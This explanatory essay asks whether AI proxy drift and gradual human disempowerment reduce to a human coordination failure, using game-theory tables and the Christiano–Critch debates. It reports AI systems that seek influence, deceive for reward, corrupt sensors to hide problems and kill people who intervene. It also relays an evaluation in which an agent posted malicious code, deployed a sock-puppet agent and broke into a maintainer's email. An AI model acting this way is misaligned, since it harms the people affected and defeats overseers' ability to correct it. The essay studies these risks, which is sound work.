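# AI proxy drift without power-seeking systems: is it a human coordination failure?

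## What is proxy drift, and what changes if no AI system seeks power?

People often want things they can't measure directly, so they measure a proxy instead, such as reported crime for actual crime or exam grades for learning. Proxy drift is the gap between what an organisation or a machine optimises and what people want, and it grows as the optimisation gets stronger. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could widen this gap until people can no longer steer their own societies. The result may be a disaster even if no machine wants power, companies still have owners and states still have governments. This differs from the better-known story of AI catastrophe, in which a machine wants power and takes it.

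British league tables, for example, ranked schools by how many pupils got at least a grade C in their GCSEs, exams taken at about sixteen. Schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between C and D, because moving one of them up to a C raised the school's figure, while helping a weak pupil from an F to an E did not. The figure could go up with little change in what the pupils as a whole had learned. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

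Part of this is statistical. Suppose a school's score is the sum of good teaching and exam coaching, which vary independently and by the same amount from school to school, each along a bell curve. Coaching will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above normal in the top scorer out of ten schools, and about 3.4 in the top scorer out of a million. The harder search roughly triples the part of the score that comes from extra coaching, but it does the same for good teaching, so the school it picks still teaches better. The more serious problem is that a stronger search also finds more ways of raising the score that damage what it stands for, such as pushing weak pupils out before the exam.

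### Part I: getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, applied this worry to AI in his two-part online essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I distinguishes goals whose results can be measured quickly from goals whose results can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever would sway him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether an attempt was good. That person has to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Christiano also contrasts improving reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing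 effective control over resources.

Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage. Machine learning increases it, because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep those that score best, but this only works when there is a way to score them. Human thought and discussion about the future currently do much to shape that future. Christiano claims that their influence will weaken relative to reasoning refined by trial and error, and that trial and error works best for measurable goals.

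People will try to harness AI by building proxies for what they care about, and these will work for a while before they stop tracking those goals. Companies will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until the most profitable strategies are mostly manipulation, theft, extortion and regulatory capture. Investors in these companies will try to use the proceeds to change the world, but end up with advisers who merely persuade them that they have. Police forces will reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who would complain. Lawmakers, or the systems that draft for them, will produce legislation that seems to address real problems, and eventually the easiest way to do that will be to undermine people's ability to perceive the problems. The police and legislation cases are worse than the others because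 the optimisation damages the evidence that would reveal the drift.

In Christiano's account, people notice when a proxy has gone bad, improve it, and add restrictions against the worst abuses. If a police force suppresses complaints, for example, a city can commission an independent survey of victims and judge the force by that. But each repair depends on someone understanding what went wrong, which becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning as the system grows more complex. So people turn the repairs over to trial and error as well. That process needs its own measure of success, so the same problem returns one level up, perhaps on a longer timescale. Eventually, large attempts at reform run into the combined resistance of millions of optimisers with simple goals. They don't need to conspire, because if a new rule would cut profits, every system that maximises some company's profits has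 a reason to work against it, much as lobbyists do now.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, and populist movements push for change without knowing what to change. Some states try to slow the process and fall behind. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and educated people can reasonably disagree about whether the purposes these systems serve are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

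Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised two doubts about the mechanism in an exchange with Christiano under the post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*. One was that bad proxies hurt the organisations that pursue them. For example, he argued that a firm chasing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one chasing sustainable revenue. Christiano replied that long-run survival and long-run earnings are easy to measure too, and that firms do well by exploiting the continuity between these and their short-term targets. That seems right, but it changes the worry a little, because the proxies that win out may track an organisation's lasting success very well and still have little to do with what its customers want.

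People can't train an AI system by trial and error on tasks that take decades, so they will train it on short ones and hope the skill carries over. Ngo's other reason for doubt was that a system that understands the world might then understand the hard-to-measure goal its users had in mind, as a new employee understands spoken instructions. Christiano agreed that this could happen, and thought people would most likely find techniques that work. But he argued that a system that learned to plan over longer periods wouldn't necessarily learn to pursue what nobody measured. He called this an open empirical question. Part I therefore describes what might follow if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what people intend.

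### Part II: systems that want influence

In Part II the danger comes from influence-seeking systems, which act to gain or keep influence, whatever task people gave them. Training searches through a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking policy would score well, because good work is a reliable way to earn more responsibility. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce one. One reason for fear is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, and it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

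Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", the systems behave well until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if much of that automation failed at once. They then stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

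Christiano writes that there "isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. In the exchange with Ngo, about two years after the essay, he said that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. He expected reality to be a mixture of the two, and thought the "whimper" of Part I might itself end abruptly.

He meant the AI systems in both parts to be capable and to pursue goals, and both parts end with AI in control of the future. The systems differ in the goal they pick up in training, which is high scores in Part I and influence in Part II. Many readers took the Part I systems for simple tools. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* is a comment correcting that reading, which its writer admits to having shared.

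### Part I without Part II

The premise is that Part I happens and Part II does not, so proxy drift occurs but no AI system seeks power. If AI systems were plotting to take over, human disunity would be at most one of several causes of what follows. Excluding such systems is necessary to find out whether proxy drift alone is caused by people failing to act together.

This premise excludes any AI system that tries to gain or keep power for itself. It still allows people, firms and states to seek power, including by using AI. For example, a company whose software finds that capturing a regulator is more profitable than serving customers fits the premise if the software acts to increase the company's profit and not its own power.

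A scenario without power-seeking AI can still include deception, as long as a system deceives only because some measure rewards it. There is already evidence that this happens. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even when instructed to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, or fooled by different things, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight outside the experiment. But training the models to compete for a score was enough to produce deception, without anyone giving them an interest in lying or in power.

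In principle, we can tell the two kinds of system apart by changing the measure. If a policing system hides complaints because they count against it, it no longer benefits from hiding them once the city scores it on a survey of victims instead, though it might then benefit from tampering with the survey. An influence-seeking system would adapt to the new measure and keep looking for ways to gain influence. In practice, the test is hard to run because both kinds of system score well and neither gains by revealing which kind it is.

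A recent case falls close to the boundary. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. In Christiano's account, all of this served the challenge, which puts the case on the Part I side. Yet access to someone else's email is a small amount of power, and a system that gains enough power for the sake of its task begins to look like one that seeks it. The premise that no AI system seeks power is a stipulation about systems' goals, and it gets harder to apply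 as systems become more capable.

It is also not a forecast, and certainly not Christiano's. In a November 2026 interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover within the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them would be powerless to do so (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). That definition doesn't require the systems to want power for its own sake, so Part I, carried to its end, might satisfy it.

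### What would make it a catastrophe

Part I need not involve killing. In the comments under his essay, Christiano said that people could probably build systems that don't kill people, for instance by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video, and that an AI killing everyone is a Part II worry. In Part I, people lose the ability to decide where their society goes. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if people lived comfortably. That definition covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including its ability to steer its own future.

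Most AI safety research aims at a remedy that Christiano calls intent alignment. Pace (2020), summarizing the essay and its discussion, defines it as ensuring that AI systems are "trying to do what their creators want". Its smallest case is single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably tries to do what its one user or owner wants. Keeping a system doing what people want usually means giving up some speed, money or capability, a loss called the alignment tax. For example, a firm that has staff check every decision its purchasing software makes loses time that a rival saves by skipping the checks.

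Single-single alignment would remove much of what goes wrong in Part I, where the individual systems pursue the wrong goal, but it may not be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest later account of a catastrophe without a coordinated bid for power by AI, in which humans slowly and lastingly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these societal systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. Once AI does the work, the state no longer has that reason, and votes and purchases lose force too. The account includes something like Part I, since AI will also pursue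 existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, but the drift it describes can occur while every AI system does what its instructions specify. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some evasion of safeguards, because the more value a safeguard gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

In both accounts, people may still hold elections, own companies and sign orders. Would they have to fail to act together for any of this to become catastrophic, or could it also happen if humanity acted as one? Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, by law, ownership or office. Effective control is the power to make outcomes follow what people want, and to notice and reverse the ones they don't. Can people keep formal authority after they have lost effective control?

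## What would it mean to call the catastrophe a coordination failure?

In a coordination failure, people end up in an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached by acting together. People often use the term more loosely, for any disaster humanity could have avoided by behaving better. The stricter definition is more useful because the loose one fits nearly every man-made disaster, including those in which everyone cooperated. The stricter one covers some ways of losing control to AI but not others, and the difference is easiest to see in small two-player games.

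### Three games about giving up control

Suppose states A and B must each choose whether to keep control of their economies and armies, with people checking the important decisions, or delegate those decisions to AI systems that optimise measurable proxies. Delegating is faster and cheaper, but it may be irreversible. In each cell of the tables, the first number is what state A gets and the second what state B gets. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

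The two states might be in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping control. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping control. So whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. Both therefore delegate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping control. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

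Promises to keep control are worth little because each state gains by breaking its promise, so the states have to change the payoffs. Delegating is always worth 1 more than keeping control, so a penalty of more than 1 would deter it if someone could detect delegation and impose the penalty. Fear of retaliation could also work if the states face the same choice repeatedly. A state that delegates gains 1 until its rival notices and follows, and then loses 2 in every later period.

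In a stag hunt, by contrast, each state wants to keep control as long as the other does:

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If one state keeps control, the other gets 4 by also keeping control and 3 by delegating. But a state that keeps control while its rival delegates gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should keep control only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Two states that both want to keep control can therefore both give it up only because they don't trust each other. If inspectors can show each state that the other is keeping control, both will continue to do so without the threat of penalties.

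Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would be a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also powerful enough to destroy a state that loses control of it, so both states would prefer that nobody built it. They might still build it if either doubts that the other will hold back. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it thought these outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead, but it would hold back if it were sure that China would too.

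Which game the states are playing depends on how dangerous it is to build. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side loses 1 by building and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, a loss of 10 for each side. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, so neither side wants to start, but each would build if the other did, because it would expect −6 by building and −10 by holding back. If the other numbers stay the same, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side would build whatever the other did.

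A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a more general version. Let W be the gain from winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance that it escapes. A side that builds while its rival pauses gets (1 − q)W − qD on average, and each side gets 0 if both pause. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only when q is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if D equals W and 10% if D is nine times W. If the risk is above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt.

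In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two AI firms that choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities exceed it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to abandon. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader pauses to let the threshold catch up, is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

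Public debate tends to mix these games up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma in its headline. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's reason for not pausing was that "the Chinese won't pause". That reason fits a stag hunt better, because in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would want to go ahead even if China paused.

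These models are about building AI that might escape control altogether. The dangers of delegating to systems that don't seek power would probably appear more slowly and be harder to recognise. That would make a prisoner's dilemma more likely, because a state that sees little danger has little reason to hold back.

It also makes states more likely to misjudge the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and point out that states act on the harm they expect from losing control, even if they are wrong about it. If both expect little harm, they race. If they expect more, the outcome depends on trust, and if they expect very great harm, both pause. So two states that underestimate the danger may race when accurate beliefs would have let them pause.

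A mistake can also do all the damage without any rivalry:

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A delegates | 2, 2 | believed 5, 5; actual 1, 1 |

Both states believe that each will get a payoff of 5 if they hand their economies to one linked system of AI managers, but each will actually get 1. They negotiate a treaty, check each other's compliance and keep every promise, and the result is a disaster. If they had known the true payoffs, each would have kept control of its economy whatever the other did.

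This outcome technically meets the definition of a coordination failure, because both states would have preferred the payoff of 3 that they could have had by keeping control together. But the definition is meant to pick out harm that comes from acting separately, and these states acted together. Better coordination would only have brought the disaster sooner. They made a shared mistake because they lacked knowledge.

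*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this kind of error with rival cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. If it isn't, good information may be enough to stop them. Grace noted in the earlier essay that the whole world avoids eating sand, and this takes no treaty because almost nobody would gain by eating it.

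Game theorists often use "coordination failure" only for cases like the stag hunt, where the better outcome is stable once the parties reach it. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines "miscoordination" even more narrowly, as failure among agents that have the same goal. In one of its experiments, a language model trained on American driving rules pulled over to the right for an emergency vehicle, while another trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The paper classifies collective action problems as "conflict" instead. In the wide sense that matters for AI catastrophe, both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can produce coordination failures.

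### Other failures that go by the same name

Besides collective action problems and mistrust, people also use the name for ignorance, principal-agent problems, short-sightedness and conflicts of values.

Ignorance ruins the two states that make a shared mistake, but that ignorance need not involve a false theory about AI. If a police force hides its failures well enough, as in Christiano's account of proxy drift, a hundred cities that pool their efforts may be no better than one at discovering them.

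A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for others has different interests from theirs. For example, a minister might have an AI system decide benefit claims because it will shorten the queue before an election, though voters would rather have correct decisions. This could happen in every country even if the ministers all agreed with one another, so it is not a coordination failure among them.

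Short-sighted people may delegate to AI because it benefits them for twenty years, even though the harm afterwards is much greater. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, includes a scenario in which people justify relying on AI by saying they don't care what happens in twenty years. A world government could be just as short-sighted, so this is not necessarily a coordination failure. But impatience can also cause one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that put less weight on future profits are harder to keep from racing.

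Finally, some people may want what others would call a catastrophe. They may think that AI systems deserve to inherit the future, or hope to use AI to rule over others. If they get their way, everyone else will have lost a conflict. It would be wrong to call this a coordination failure, because there was no alternative that everyone would have preferred.

A treaty between states wouldn't solve any of these problems unless it also brought better evidence, more accountable officials, more patience or a compromise over values.

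### Four readings of "reduces to"

The claim that the catastrophe reduces to a coordination failure could mean any of the following:

- Coordination failure is necessary, so that people who acted together would avoid the catastrophe.
- It is sufficient given the technology, so that once such AI systems exist, failing to coordinate is enough to bring the catastrophe about.
- It is the best explanation of the catastrophe.
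- It is the best place to intervene.

A necessary condition for a harm, the explanation of it and the best way to prevent it can differ. A house fire needs oxygen, but nobody would name oxygen as the explanation if the wiring was faulty. And the best way to prevent deaths may be to fit a smoke alarm, even though the lack of one didn't start the fire.

Different evidence would also refute each reading. One convincing case in which a united humanity loses control would refute the claim that coordination failure is necessary. The claim that it is sufficient would fail if people could keep control without coordinating. This might happen if shareholders and officials all held on to their own power for selfish reasons, without any agreement.

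Whether coordination or alignment better explains a loss of control depends on the comparison. Coordination explains the difference between a world that loses control and one with the same AI but better institutions. If the second world instead has the same institutions but a better understanding of AI, alignment explains the difference. To find the best place to intervene, we also need to know what each remedy costs and how likely it is to work.

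### The unity test and its twin

The unity test checks whether coordination failure is necessary for an outcome. We suppose that all humans act as one decision-maker, with the technology and people's knowledge unchanged, and ask whether the outcome would still occur. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt it would not, because a single decision-maker in charge of both states would keep control in both. In the shared mistake it would, because the decision-maker would delegate hoping for a payoff of 5 and get 1. Researchers have also built formal models without rivalry, in which a single principal gives an agent a proxy to pursue.

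The test is better at refuting the claim than at confirming it. If a catastrophe would happen even to a united humanity, it doesn't require a coordination failure. But if unity would prevent the catastrophe, a treaty still might not, because unity also removes principal-agent problems and conflicts of values. A single decision-maker has no officials with interests of their own and nobody to disagree with about values.

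The answer may also depend on what a united humanity knows and when it unites. If one company has hidden evidence that its systems are drifting, people who agree on everything may still miss it unless they also pool their knowledge. If people united today, they could slow down before they depend on AI, but in thirty years they might no longer be able to.

The counterpart to the unity test is to ask whether the outcome would still occur if each AI system did what its own user or owner wants, which is single-single alignment. If the systems instead had to do what humanity as a whole wants, they would also have to settle people's disagreements, and the test would no longer separate alignment from coordination.

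*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies much the same test to the account by Kulveit and colleagues. It concludes that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power and everyone else without it. Its rough guess is that scenarios in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

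Both tests can give the same answer for one story. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge the systems by results. As in Part I of his earlier essay, people keep repairing the measures, here by adding sensors and audits, until nobody understands the machinery any more. States sign treaties that seem to work, but the machinery's only real goal is that nobody reports a problem. Eventually the systems corrupt the sensors so that the reports look perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

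Partway through this story, people still understood enough to shut everything down, but no country could do it alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. A united humanity could have stopped at that point, though it might not have wanted to, since people were healthier and happier by every measure they had. Alignment might also have prevented the catastrophe, because systems that did what their owners wanted would have reported problems instead of hiding them.

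### Does the claim prove too much?

Christiano posted that story soon after Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, published a similar one about a "production web" of competing automated companies. When they discussed Critch's story in 2021, Christiano agreed that coordination ability is a critical causal factor in almost any story of existential risk. But a claim that broad doesn't explain what is dangerous about AI. If several countries could deflect an asteroid but argued over who should pay until it hit, that would be a coordination failure too. Christiano thought that every such story involves some other problem, which people would like to cooperate to solve, and that we can compare working on cooperation with working on that problem directly.

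Critch replied that his view was closer to "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem" than to the claim that cooperation itself was the problem. He thought that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they broadly agreed, but added that people would also be more likely to align AI systems if they were wiser or smarter. On that view, coordination looks like one of several general abilities that would help with almost anything.

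This objection is strongest against the claim that coordination failure is necessary, which may be true but not very informative. Still, the unity test does separate some catastrophes from others, since unity would not save humanity from an asteroid too large to deflect. Coordination may also matter more for AI than for most other dangers, because a state or company can gain an advantage over its rivals by delegating to AI.

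Christiano also argued that good single-single alignment would basically resolve the problem in Critch's story. People in the story adopt less reliably aligned AI because it is more capable, and even the shareholders eventually receive no profits from the companies they nominally own. If alignment required giving up less capability, they would have less reason to make that trade. Critch replied that owners might demand only enough reliability to stay ahead of their competitors. Companies could then still compete by giving up more and more human control.

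Alignment and coordination affect each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lower alignment tax would shrink the advantage a state gains by delegating alone. If the payoff for doing so fell from 4 to 2.5, a state would no longer want to delegate while its rival kept control, and the game would become a stag hunt. Coordination can also help with alignment, because companies that agree to slow down have more time to make their systems safe.

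AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that Critch presented his story as a failure of coordination, while Christiano presented his as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that the stories would no longer seem very plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed.

### Dividing the risk between two flaws

An example with invented numbers makes Shah's view more precise. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe depends on how well people coordinate and on whether AI systems are aligned with their owners:

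| | Misaligned AI | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 20% | 2% |
| Good coordination | 4% | 1% |

Fixing coordination alone removes 16 percentage points of risk, and fixing alignment alone removes 18. Fixing both removes only 19. So one person could blame poor coordination for 80% of the original risk and another could blame misalignment for 90% of it. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when several exposures contribute to a disease. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the separate shares may add up to more than 100%.

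The overlap arises because most of the risk requires both flaws. Of the 19 points, poor coordination produces 1 even when AI is aligned, and misalignment produces 3 even when people coordinate well. The other 15 appear only when both flaws are present, so fixing either flaw removes them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives shares that do add up. It averages the effect of each repair over the two possible orders. Fixing coordination removes 16 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 8.5. Fixing alignment removes 18 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 10.5. Each flaw gets the points it produces alone plus half of the 15 that require both.

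This is a reasonable way to summarise how much each flaw contributes, if one accepts the numbers in the table. But splitting the 15 points equally is a convention, and no discovery about AI or institutions could show it to be right or wrong. The shares also depend on how one counts the flaws. Suppose good coordination takes two agreements, one among companies and one among states, and neither helps without the other. Averaging over three repairs then gives alignment 13 of the 19 points and each agreement 3, although no risk in the table has changed.

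The table, unlike the split, shows that coordination failure is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. A 4% risk remains when people coordinate well, and people avoid catastrophe 80% of the time even when AI is misaligned and coordination fails. The table does support the weaker claim that coordination failure makes catastrophe five times as likely when AI is misaligned.

A larger share doesn't make something a better place to intervene, either. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains that epidemiologists sometimes use such shares only to sum up what they know about causes, with no intervention in mind. Someone choosing what to work on also needs to know the chance of success. Suppose the same effort has a 10% chance of fixing coordination and a 5% chance of fixing alignment. Working on coordination would then remove 1.6 points of risk on average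 and working on alignment 0.9, even though alignment has the larger Shapley share.

Christiano had the impression that improving cooperation is a better investment than some ways of making people smarter, but a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed, with the caveat that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, for example, a state that becomes surer that its rival will delegate has more reason to delegate too. Shah guessed that technical researchers would currently do more good by working on alignment than on coordination. But he thought this difference mattered less for any one person than which of the two they found more interesting, and Critch emphatically agreed.

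## Does competition make people give up control they would rather keep?

The best argument for calling the catastrophe a coordination failure starts from the disadvantage faced by anyone who tries to prevent it alone. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects states that slow the process down to quickly lose economic and military ground to those that don't. He adds that looking prosperous is one of the goals the AI systems optimise, so a state that slows down will also look worse than its neighbours on the measures its citizens use to judge their government. Leaders might understand the danger and want to keep control, but delegate anyway because they think being weaker than a rival would be worse.

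This argument holds only if people want to keep control as long as others do too, and if keeping it while others give it up would put them at a greater disadvantage than they could bear. Researchers disagree mainly about how large that disadvantage is.

### The production web

Critch gave a detailed version of the argument in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors instead of one. The main story goes like this:

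1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it. Some replace even their chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade with one another. With robots that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
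4. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. It is also hard to sue the firms, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
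6. People eventually become certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the factories and can't get past their defences. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until nobody is left.

The software in this story was trained by rewarding productive business, and it has whatever goals that training happened to produce. Nobody gave it a goal of taking power, though the ending, with its defended factories, barely fits the premise that no AI system seeks power.

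Critch then changes the details, but every version ends with human extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax these rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance, and no government can shut the firms down without a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. In a much faster version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency go through the whole process in a couple of years.

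Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same outcome no matter which agents carry out which steps. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

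In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that automates too slowly loses business until it speeds up or another firm replaces it. It therefore makes little difference if one board refuses to automate or engineers fix one AI system. Critch applies the same idea to war. In his example, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has, and a malfunction in one system kills everyone. If people watch the detectors instead, but have public orders to retaliate in the same way, a false alarm also kills everyone.

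Critch thinks we can describe the production web either as the combined behaviour of many agents or as the effect of competitive pressure, much as chemistry and biology can each describe the human body. The first description suggests making sure that each AI system strongly prefers not to push humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people replace managers with AI through a series of small, sensible decisions, because any firm that refuses is at an immediate disadvantage. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies will give up control step by step in this way until humanity dies out this century.

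Critch chose the endings of his stories, so the fact that several end the same way doesn't show that the real process would be robust. The stories also depend on inefficient firms quickly losing out to competitors. One reader objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated ones. Critch also acknowledges that some industries have competed to raise their safety standards instead of lowering them.

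### Boards that stop checking

Christiano didn't see why the owners in this story end up with nothing. He argued that an AI system that did what its shareholders wanted would also automate the firm, trade with other firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders liked. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss the problem with the board if things were going wrong.

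Critch replied that by then the board would have told the automated chief executive to check in less often. At first, it meets the board regularly, and the directors' corrections keep its decisions close to what they want. Then the directors notice that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell it to act without them more often. It may warn them that its decisions will drift away from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one. Critch called this a bargaining failure.

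Christiano thought this system was clearly misaligned. It keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back unless you check on them every day. If the system were aligned, the board could stop the meetings without losing much.

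They also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a high degree up to perfection, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If a system has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, and its mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly make a mistake in a million decisions. But it would make only about a hundred, which may be an excellent record if people can correct them. Critch's calculation is alarming only if a single mistake can be fatal or if mistakes build up.

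Christiano is right that this system lacks single-single alignment, but that doesn't explain why directors would keep using it after it has warned them about the drift. Critch argues that each board accepts a little more drift because its rivals do. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, sided with Christiano and thought the story was very hard to tell without an extreme failure of single-single alignment. But he also wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

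Which diagnosis is right affects what people should do. If the problem is misalignment, the remedy is to build systems that boards can trust without meetings. If it is a bargaining failure, a law requiring every company to hold the meetings might be enough, even with imperfect systems.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and companies could follow such a law cheaply. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system is badly misaligned, and following the law would be very expensive. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company that wants to compete.

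### How much does it cost to keep human aims?

Christiano thought competition would be far too weak to push human aims aside unless alignment itself turned out to be hard. He imagined an economy in which people save and reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one person saves only 95%. He said that person's share of the world would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

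Under the simplest model of growth, the loss is smaller. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, so that each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction they save. Let S be the average savings rate, s the rate of the person who saves less, and G the factor by which the economy grows. That person's wealth grows by a factor of G^(s/S), so their share of the total is multiplied by G^(s/S − 1). With S at 99% and G at 10,000, the results are:

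| Savings rate | Fraction of the original share that remains |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.01 |

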